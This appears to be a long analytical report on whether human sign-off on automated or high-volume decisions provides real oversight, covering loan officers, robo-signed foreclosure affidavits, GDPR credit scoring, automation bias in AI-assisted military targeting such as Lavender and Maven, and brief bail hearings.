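Whoever prepares the file determines what the officer sees. The officer can depart from the score, and the second signer can overrule the officer, but that check adds little if the signer looks only at the first signature. The bank's managers also decide which cases reach a person. At the bank in Baer and Schnall's *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021), software decided 68% of requests in one month (64,950 of 95,041).

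### Approvals over the working day

Baer and Schnall studied requests from businesses, typically ones struggling to pay, to change the terms of an existing loan. The debt existed whatever the officer decided, so the researchers could follow repayment for 12 months after refusals as well as approvals. With new loans, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The study covers 26,501 decisions that 30 full-time officers made in March 2016. Officers decided an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40% of them. Refusal was the default because it left the contract unchanged. Refusals were also slightly quicker, coming 11.2 minutes after the officer's previous decision, compared with 12.9 minutes for approvals.

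| Time of decision | Estimated approval rate for a typical request |
|---|---|
| Before 11 a.m. | 36.3% |
| 11 a.m. to noon | 33.2% |
| Noon to 1 p.m. | 32.3% |
| 1 to 2 p.m. | 32.1% |
| 2 to 3 p.m. | 34.0% |
| 3 to 4 p.m. | 36.5% |
| 4 to 5 p.m. | 35.5% |
| After 5 p.m. | 32.5% |

The largest dip was about 4 percentage points, closer to the 6 points in the arraignment study than to the collapse in the first parole study. Which officer decided the case mattered more than the time of day, as with the arraignment judges. In the researchers' model, the median difference between an officer and a randomly chosen colleague of the same rank was more than three times the largest dip.

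To estimate the cost of the dips, Baer and Schnall modelled what would have happened if officers had treated every request as they did before 11 a.m. The officers would have approved about 569 more requests. Borrowers repaid 53% of the time after an approval and 39% after a refusal, and part of this gap remained after Baer and Schnall controlled for recorded risk factors. They applied the remaining gap to the 569 requests and estimated about 32 extra repayments, worth $509,023 for the month.

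This figure is much less certain than it looks. It comes to about $15,900 per extra repayment, while the median loan balance was $3,570, so a few large loans probably account for much of the total. The estimate also depends on approval having caused the extra repayments. Officers may instead have approved borrowers who seemed more reliable in ways the database did not record, and who would have repaid more often anyway. Finally, the estimate doesn't subtract the cost of giving unneeded concessions to the roughly 230 of the 569 borrowers who repaid despite the refusal.

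The dips are better supported, but their cause is unclear. The bank's system recorded when an officer registered a decision, but not when the officer took a break or did other work. Officers started between 8 and 10 a.m., so at 11 a.m. one might have been working for three hours and another for one. The study therefore measures the effect of time of day, not of the number of earlier decisions.

Baer and Schnall checked whether officers put off long cases until after lunch, as Glöckner had suggested for the parole judges. Time per case did not predict approval, and the midday dip remained when they controlled for it. The check is rough because their measure of time per case includes any break since the previous decision.

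A study of financial analysts comes closer to measuring volume. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists it as covering 386,924 forecasts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, they became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts such as following other analysts. Their busiest days may also have had the most news to absorb, so the number of forecasts might not be the only cause.

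### How one file affects the next

A loan officer's decision can also depend on the previous file. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses data from an experiment with loan officers from Indian banks, who averaged ten years' experience. In each session, an officer judged six real past applications in random order, with no quota or time limit. The officers knew that their decisions would affect their own pay but not any borrower.

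The experimenters randomly assigned officers to one of three pay schemes. The last column of the table shows how much less likely officers were to approve a file if they had approved the one before. It covers only moderate officers, who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions.

| Pay scheme | Approving a good loan | Approving a bad loan | Rejecting any loan | Fall in approval after an approval |
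|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | 23 points |
| Stronger | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | about 5 points |
| Strongest | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | about 5 points |

The order of the files reversed about 9% of moderate officers' decisions under flat pay. Across all officers on flat pay, approving one file lowered the chance of approving the next by 8 percentage points. The effect was not statistically significant under the two stronger schemes. Across all schemes, officers were 7.5 percentage points less likely to approve a file after two approvals than after two rejections.

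Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a short random sequence alternates more often than it does. A gambler who has seen several heads expects tails, and an officer who has just approved two loans may expect the third to be bad before opening the file. They could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an average application looks worse after a good one. They found smaller effects of the same kind among US asylum judges and baseball umpires.

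Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a bad loan was more likely after a good one. Two facts suggest that officers weren't responding to this pattern. The experimenters had told them that the files were a random sample, and the effect was weakest when accuracy paid best, which is when officers who had noticed the pattern should have used it most.

Better incentives seem to have made officers rely more on the file and less on what they expected to find. Officers who spent longer on a file also showed less bias, but they chose how long to spend, so careful readers may already have been less biased. Fatigue probably didn't cause the bias, since a session had only six files. A manager wouldn't notice the problem from approval rates, because an officer who alternates too much between approving and rejecting can still approve a normal share of loans.

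Overall, the officers classified about 65% of the loans correctly. About two-thirds of the loans were good, so approving every file unread would have scored slightly higher. The officers stopped 38% of the bad loans but also rejected 22% of the good ones. These rates are approximate because the experiment counted any loan that the original bank had refused as bad, and nobody knows whether those borrowers would have repaid.

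### Signing 400 documents a day

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. If the borrower contests the case, the lender can ask for judgment without a trial, supported by an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who claims to know the facts. Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage, along with deeds and other foreclosure documents. In the Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day.

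Stephan said an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, so he must have spent far less time on most. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer, Halting Foreclosures in 23 States* puts the time available at 1.5 minutes per document.

He compared the main figures in each affidavit with GMAC's computer system and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph or check that the loan papers were attached, although he swore in the Maine case affidavit that a true copy was attached. A notary certified his signature without seeing him sign.

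Everyone in the process relied on someone else to check the facts. Stephan agreed in Florida that he took the documents at face value because his team had checked them. His team did not verify the information and relied on outside lawyers to get it right. The lawyers took instructions from another unit at GMAC on which company was entitled to foreclose. Finally, the judge relied on Stephan's oath.

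The practice became known as robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* notes that testimony from staff at several large mortgage companies, including J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo, raised the same concerns. In testimony included in ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, a Chase employee said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge."

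The discovery halted foreclosures in 23 states. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, called GMAC's conduct "a potential fraud on the court," according to National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer*. In 2012, GMAC's parent company and four other large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states.

Tiredness explains little of Stephan's behaviour. He described making the same limited check of every affidavit, at any time of day, and believed that this followed company policy. GMAC had trained him for the role by having him sit beside another team leader for three days, with no written materials. He had never been trained in quality assurance, and his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed.

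With fewer documents, Stephan could have read each affidavit, but he still could not have vouched for most of its contents. He had never worked in the payments department and did not know how GMAC kept its payment data accurate. Comparing an affidavit with those data could reveal a mistyped balance but not a payment that GMAC had failed to record. In a seeded test, he would probably have caught wrong totals, but by his own account he would have overlooked every missing attachment, even on a quiet day, because looking for them was not part of his job.

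The depositions don't show how many people wrongly lost their homes. Many of the borrowers probably did owe the money, and in those cases the false part of the affidavit was what the signer claimed to know. But a court that receives such an affidavit still loses its protection against cases where the debt is wrong.

### When the score is already the decision

A loan officer's review can also become a formality if the bank nearly always follows the score. This matters under EU law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

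The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

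The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with low scores. The score therefore had a significant effect on the applicant, even though the bank, rather than the company that produced the score, sent the refusal.

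The judges were also concerned about a gap in legal protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff followed the score in almost all cases. That is roughly the practical result, but the court treated the calculation of the score as the decision, and that step was automatic whatever a loan officer did later. The court did not examine how bank staff reviewed applications.

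The judgment also leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. The finding about "almost all cases" can't settle this by itself, for the same reason that a high approval rate can't prove rubber-stamping. A bank could test whether its officers read the files by giving them some files with deliberately wrong scores and seeing whether they notice.

The ruling does not ban credit scoring. The GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. According to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition Automated Decision Making Applies Credit Scoring*, the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores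 but not their calculation.

Even under an exception, applicants must be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. For a credit score, this is useful only if the person handling the complaint has the authority to change the result and can see the data behind the score, because a bank employee who sees only the score has little basis for judging whether it is right.

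## When a machine proposes and a person confirms: approving military strikes

A commander who approves a strike that software has proposed is in a similar position to a loan officer who sees only a credit score. But a mistaken strike does far more harm than a bad loan, and the commander may never find out about the mistake, as a lender would. Whether the approval protects anyone depends on how well people catch a machine's errors. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and operators of technical equipment.

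### What experiments show about automation bias

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separately examines what happens when a decision aid gives wrong advice and when it gives none. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine didn't report it is an error of omission.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simple simulator, some of them with an aid that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. Both groups could see the gauges, which were always right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

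Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. The pilots shut the engine down even though no other instrument showed a fire, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and attributed the errors largely to attention. People monitor a machine poorly while doing other tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers caught an automated system's failures efficiently when watching it was their only task. Volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many more failures, especially when the system's reliability never varied.

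Training helps only partly because it doesn't free up attention. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed problems the system didn't report as often as before. Working in pairs made no difference. After Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let trainees experience a diagnostic aid's failures, the trainees checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but some still accepted a wrong one. In experiments of this kind, people have accepted wrong advice even after opening all the data that contradicted it, so a log of what they opened would make them look careful.

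The effect of accountability depends on what people expect to be judged on. Students made fewer errors when experimenters held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for speed or a different task. Telling the airline pilots they would have to answer for their decisions made no clear difference, although those who felt more responsible double-checked more often.

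Newer studies find the same bias with AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an algorithm. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew the most were better balanced. Few participants were soldiers, so the result may not apply to trained staff.

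Accepting advice is not always bias. If an aid is right 90% of the time and an unaided person 80% of the time, always following the aid produces fewer errors, but the person stops none of the aid's mistakes. Lecture slides from NASA describe a related trade-off, in which more automation brings larger benefits when the machine works and larger problems when it fails.

### From nomination to strike

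The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how US forces practise it. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out any they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. In general, each reviewer can check a different part of the case for a strike.

| Reviewer | Typical material | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer may miss |
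|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or imagery analyst | Images, reports, objects highlighted by software | Whether the label fits the image and other sources agree | Objects that the software did not highlight |
| Targeting specialist | A database entry giving the site's location and function | Whether the entry fits recent images | Notes stored in a separate system |
| Lawyer | A summary of the file and the expected civilian harm | Whether an attack would be lawful if the summary is true | Errors in the underlying facts |
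| Commander | A ranked list with options for attack | Whether the strike serves the operation | The original intelligence |
| Launch crew | Coordinates, weapon and timing | Whether the weapon will hit the assigned point | What is at that point, if the crew is far away |

A series of reviewers gives much more protection than one only if their errors are independent. Suppose four people each miss 20% of bad targets. If their errors are independent, 0.16% of bad targets get past all four, but if they all rely on the same wrong database entry, as many as 20% do. GMAC's foreclosure papers had the same weakness.

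The default outcome can also differ from the formal rule. A strike officially needs approval, but if commanders have ordered staff to complete a large target list by a certain date, a site stays on the list unless someone objects.

### Uruzgan: more than three hours of watching

In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone, working from Nevada, followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours. A US special forces team was nearby, and the crew took the passengers for insurgents. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying villagers. The attack killed as many as 23 of them, according to the official US inquiry.

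Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew had deprived the ground commander of vital information. Analysts in Florida watching the same video had reported children in the convoy, but the crew played down their reports. McHale also criticised command posts for failing to analyse information they already had.

Military officials later told The New York Times that information overload was an underlying cause. The drone team had been monitoring the video while handling dozens of instant messages and radio exchanges. This fits the finding that people monitor less well when other tasks compete for their attention. But overload can't explain everything, because the crew received the reports of children and discounted them. No software had nominated the convoy, so people can defer to an early human judgment much as they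 do to a machine's.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, described an AI system of the same name that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to the article, the system marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants whom the military might kill. The account came from six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

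Abraham also reported that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a 2021 book on humans and AI under a pen name. The book described people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving new targets.

Officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. One said he handled dozens a day and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence, and they usually checked only that the target was male.

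The reported error rate was 10%. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples of people wrongly identified, such as a man with the same name as a Hamas member or someone who had inherited a phone number. If an officer reviewed 40 targets in a day, about four would be mistakes at that rate. Checking that the target was male would catch mistakes that involved women, but not a man who shared a Hamas member's name, even if the officer spent an hour on the check. The share of mistakes officers could catch was therefore limited by what they checked as well as by how long they took.

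Volume alone doesn't explain the short checks either. Checking 40 targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 15 minutes. The officers surely had other work, but they said the army had also told them a fuller check was unnecessary.

The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement that the Guardian published. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and did not contain a list of people eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. Before a strike, staff must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm. The military denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

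The two accounts directly conflict about whether the system rated people. They conflict less about review, because officers can skip independent checks that the military requires. The officers described what happened in the first weeks of the war, while the military mostly described its rules.

Neither side has published logs of reviews. The Guardian's report isn't independent confirmation because, as The Conversation points out, it relied on the same six officers. No one has verified how many officers worked this way, for how long, or whether anyone later in the process rejected their approvals. The 10% figure is also uncertain because it depends on whom the military counted as a militant. The accounts of six people with direct experience are still substantial evidence that such reviews took place, but not that they were universal.

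### Maven and the first day of strikes on Iran

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other data, highlights possible targets and passes requests up the chain of command. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that people can confirm or correct the AI's labels in the interface.

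The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed much of this process in exercises. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders then hoped units could make "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. The report gives no measured error rate at that speed.

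The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, and other journalists reported that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that, three weeks into the war, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day.

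Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He added that AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes his spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster." These statements rule out fully automatic strikes, but they don't describe what people checked before approving the strikes.

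### The school in Minab

That day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article that ran in the Los Angeles Times and relies on unnamed officials.

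The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a legitimate military target, and the label remained after the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a playground. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

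The old entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day. The order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for final checks. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators told Bloomberg that these staff relied on it too much. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the entry was sound, they made an error of omission like those in the flight simulators. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

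Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the mistake to people. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account because automation bias is a human error, though changing the software might reduce it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

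Staff cuts removed another possible check. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'* cites a CNN report that senior officers had received messages that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted." If the report is right, helping reviewers spot errors on the screen would not have been enough, because someone with authority also had to act on the warning.

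United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Their report is not legally binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

The Pentagon's own findings remain hard to assess. When The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary conclusions in March, officials could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the old information. Egypt Independent cites members of Congress as saying that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the full report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials intended to withhold it until after the elections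 at the earliest.

### Does speed prove rubber-stamping?

Striking 1,000 targets in a day does not necessarily rule out proper review, because the decisions need not all be made that day. Staff may have studied a fixed site such as an airfield for years, many people can review different targets at once, and several targets may belong to one base. The final approval can then be short because most of the work is already done, as with the surveillance court's applications.

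More time would not necessarily have saved the school. It had been misclassified for years before the war, and a lawyer who spent an hour on the same summary would have seen the same error. In Uruzgan, the crew had hours to watch the convoy and still misjudged it. Speed matters most when it removes a check that could have revealed the mistake, such as comparing the target's entry with a recent image. The Pentagon investigators' account suggests this happened at Minab, but it doesn't show how many other targets on the list had the same problem.

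The Lavender account is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping because the officers also said that they did not verify the intelligence and that nobody else had to. If someone else had already verified it, 20 seconds might have been enough for a final check that the file matched the target.

Civilian deaths are only an indirect measure of how well human review works. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose when the military began using AI in targeting. But the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the rise can't be attributed to AI alone.

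A military could settle much of this with its own records. The most useful record would be a complete list of nominations, including rejected ones, showing how long each reviewer spent, which files they opened and the date of the newest image. Independent analysts could then re-examine a random sample and compare how often the original reviewers rejected sound and unsound nominations. The analysts would need fresh intelligence, because they could repeat the reviewers' mistakes if they relied on the same flawed files.

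For Iran, the Pentagon could also run Palantir's new check on the first day's target list and have analysts verify what it flags. The number of bad entries they confirm would be the minimum number that reviewers missed.

Militaries could run a seeded test during exercises without risk to civilians. The 18th Airborne Corps already practises the whole process, from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Organisers could secretly add a school with an outdated military label to the target list and count how many teams remove it. If they also randomly assigned some teams to a faster pace, they could measure how much the extra speed reduces the detection rate.

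## Bail and misdemeanor courts: decisions in minutes

In the United States, a person arrested for a minor crime usually sees a judge or another court official within about two days. At this hearing, called the first appearance, the official decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. In busy courts the hearing often takes a minute or two, and some are about as short as the 20-second target checks that Israeli officers described.

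### What the official has to weigh

A misdemeanor is a crime less serious than a felony, usually punishable by no more than a year in jail. At a defendant's first appearance, a court official checks whether the police had probable cause (reasonable grounds for the arrest) and sets the terms of release. The official can accept a promise to return, called release on recognizance, add conditions such as staying away from a victim, or require bail, a sum the defendant forfeits by not coming back. Defendants who can't afford the full sum can pay a bond agent a non-refundable fee, typically 10% of the bail, to guarantee it, but those who can't afford the fee stay in jail.

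State laws often list what the official must consider. The Texas rules, which Smith (2026) cites in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, cover the offence, the person's ability to pay, criminal record and citizenship, and the safety of the victim and the community. They also forbid using bail as "an instrument of oppression." Massachusetts lists 15 factors, including family ties, employment and mental illness. A judge who considered all 15 in a two-minute hearing would have eight seconds for each.

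### ODonnell v. Harris County

The most detailed record of such hearings comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Maranda ODonnell and other people arrested for misdemeanors sued the county for jailing those who could not afford bail. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that they were likely to win and ordered changes. The evidence included recordings of 2,300 hearings, and the judge watched many hours of them before ruling.

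In 2015, police in the county arrested 50,947 people on misdemeanor charges alone. The district attorney's office put a bail amount on each charging document, using a schedule based on the charge and the person's criminal record. Most people who could pay did so and left. The rest appeared by video link before a hearing officer, up to 45 in a session, for about one to two minutes each. They almost never had a lawyer, and staff told them not to speak except to answer questions, in case they incriminated themselves.

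A county agency, Pretrial Services, had already interviewed many of them for 15 to 20 minutes and scored their risk. It could recommend a personal bond, which costs little or nothing up front and requires the person to pay a set sum only if they fail to return to court. The table shows how often hearing officers refused a personal bond in 2015.

| Pretrial Services' recommendation | Defendants | Personal bond refused |
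|---|---|---|
| Release with standard supervision | 9,388 | 56.3% |
| Release with closer supervision | 4,816 | 84.8% |
| No recommendation | 11,935 | 96.9% |
| Detain | 4,716 | 97.1% |

Officers refused most of the people the agency considered safest, but at a much lower rate than others, so these decisions were not a complete rubber stamp.

Officers usually set bail at the scheduled amount instead of adjusting it for the person. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that they did so in 88.9% of cases, while the county's expert put the figure at 80.7%. When officers changed the amount, they raised it about two-thirds of the time. They went below $500, the lowest amount on the schedule, in four cases out of nearly 51,000.

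An officer who departed from the bail schedule had not necessarily considered the case. In one recording, an officer raised bail from $5,000 to $25,000 because the defendant answered "yeah" instead of "yes."

A longer hearing did not help a man identified as D. M., who was charged with possessing less than two ounces of marijuana. His hearing lasted four and a half minutes, and the hearing officer spent most of it counting his past convictions to find the correct scheduled bail amount. D. M. said that his fiancée was pregnant, that he was the household's only earner and that he had never missed a court date. The officer refused a personal bond and set bail at $5,000. D. M. pleaded guilty the next day and went home. With more time, the officer might have counted more accurately but still given no more weight to what D. M. said.

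People still in jail could have a judge review their bail amount one business day later. According to Smith, judges changed the scheduled amount in fewer than 1% of misdemeanor cases. Hearing officers had mostly confirmed the schedule, so the judges were usually approving an amount that nobody had tailored to the defendant.

The hearing officers testified that they weighed every factor the law required. The district court accepted that they did so "in some way" but gave little credence to their claims that they considered each case carefully. It added that it was not criticising them personally, because the number of defendants made individual attention extraordinarily difficult.

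### Hearing times in Chicago and Florida

A journalist writing for The American Prospect (2017) timed 276 bail hearings in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Defendants with a public defender, the large majority, averaged 22 seconds before the judge, while those with a private lawyer averaged 166 seconds.

In 114 hearings before Judge Peggy Chiampas, the average was 150 seconds for defendants who had hired a lawyer and 25 seconds for those who had not. Chiampas denied that she treated the two groups differently or that defendants got "mere seconds." Part of the gap may arise because people who hire lawyers have more serious or complicated cases. Researchers who watched 54 Cook County hearings in 2022 measured a median of four minutes, perhaps because practice had changed or because they timed more of each hearing.

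*Three-Minute Justice* (2011), a report for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, covered misdemeanor arraignments in 21 Florida counties. Most lasted three minutes or less, and about 70% of defendants pleaded guilty or no contest at arraignment. More was at stake than at a bail hearing, because a plea leads to a conviction, or at least a sentence, without any later test of the evidence.

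### Why the hearings are so short

Caseload is the obvious explanation. Harris County started a new session every two hours, day and night, so a full session of 45 people left at most two minutes and 40 seconds for each. The studies of patent examiners and appeals courts make it plausible that such pressure changes outcomes. Fatigue is a weaker explanation, because its effects were small in the large study of bail judges.

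Malcolm Feeley studied a criminal court in New Haven, Connecticut, for *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979) and concluded that heavy caseloads were not the main cause of brief hearings. He found that a court with far fewer cases handled them in much the same way. A comparison of two courts can't settle the matter, but it suggests that extra time alone may not produce fuller hearings.

Much like the software recommendations discussed earlier, a bail schedule gives officials an answer that requires no further thought, although it is only a printed list. It can also lead them to free a dangerous person who has money or jail a harmless person who has none.

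Without a defence lawyer, there may be nobody to point out such a mistake. One woman in Harris County said she had no place to stay, apparently because she had misunderstood the question. When she learned that the answer mattered and tried to correct it, the officer cut her off and confirmed a bail amount he understood she could not pay.

Having a lawyer present may not be enough either. The American Prospect cites a report from the Cook County sheriff's office on defendants whose lawyers named a bail amount their clients could afford. One judge granted that amount in 70% of cases with a private lawyer and 1% of cases with a public defender. Differences between the cases could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

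Judges also have reasons to choose jail. A judge may face public criticism if a defendant commits a crime after release, but few people notice when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Appeals rarely expose such mistakes. Smith cites an estimate that for every 10,000 misdemeanor convictions, defendants appeal eight and win one reversal.

Some scholars think these explanations misread what the courts are doing. In *Misdemeanorland* (2018), Issa Kohler-Hausmann studied New York City's lower courts after the police began making many more arrests for minor offences. The share of cases ending in conviction fell, though it should have held steady if the courts had simply been processing guilty people faster. She argues that the courts were managing people instead of judging guilt. They kept records of each encounter, made people return repeatedly and watched whether they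 complied.

Feeley had described something similar in New Haven, where going through the process was often a greater burden than the sentence. Judges there set bail of $500 in cases likely to end in a fine of $25 or $50. In *Punishment Without Crime* (2018), Alexandra Natapoff emphasises that innocent people can be convicted because nobody seriously tests the evidence behind an arrest.

This managerial account could explain why proceedings stay short even when a court has time to spare. A two-minute hearing may be long enough to sort people by their records but is too short to examine what happened. Caseload could still be a cause, since a court with less time has more reason to sort people this way.

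### How detention produces guilty pleas

Jailed defendants often plead guilty because that is the quickest way out. Prosecutors may offer "time served," which means the days already spent in jail count as the whole sentence. A defendant who refuses may wait months for a trial, so even an innocent person can have good reason to accept.

In Harris County, 84% of detained misdemeanor defendants pleaded guilty, compared with 49% of those released. The median time to resolve a case was 3.2 days for detained defendants and 120 days for released defendants. These figures alone don't show that detention caused the pleas, because people who stayed in jail may have had longer records or faced stronger evidence.

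Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) addressed this problem using several hundred thousand misdemeanor cases from the county. They compared defendants with similar charges, records and bail amounts, and found that detention made a guilty plea 25% more likely. They also used the day of the week as a natural experiment, because people with hearings shortly before a weekend were more likely to raise the bail money, and again found that detention made guilty pleas more likely. They estimated that about 17% of the detained defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been released.

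Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) reached a similar conclusion in Philadelphia and Miami, where chance largely determined which bail judge a defendant saw. Defendants who were released only because they drew a more lenient judge were 14 percentage points less likely to be convicted, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty.

Both studies show that a bail decision can determine whether a defendant is convicted. They don't show that the extra convictions were of innocent people, because a guilty defendant who is released may also win a dismissal. A guilty plea usually ends the case, so any mistake in the bail hearing is unlikely to come to light.

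### Illinois before and after it abolished cash bail

Illinois abolished cash bail on 18 September 2023 through the Pretrial Fairness Act. Courts now release people awaiting trial, with or without conditions, unless a prosecutor asks for detention and a judge finds it necessary. The law limits the charges for which a prosecutor can ask for detention.

In *Estimating the Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act*, Stemen and colleagues observed 148 hearings in four counties in 2022 and found median lengths of 3 to 5.5 minutes. In *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin returned to the same counties in late 2023 as part of a study of 1,008 hearings across eight counties. Overall medians had barely changed, at 4 to 7 minutes, but detention hearings had medians of 10 to 30 minutes.

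The overall figure does not show how courts changed the way they divided their time. Detention was no longer at issue in many cases, and the lawyers often agreed on the conditions of release, so courts could handle these cases quickly and spend longer on contested ones.

The evidence that detention hearings became longer is limited. In the 2022 sample, prosecutors asked to hold the defendant without bail, the nearest equivalent to a detention request, in only six cases, too few for a reliable baseline. Those hearings already had a median length of 13 minutes. The researchers also watched the earlier hearings online and the later ones in person, which may have affected the comparison.

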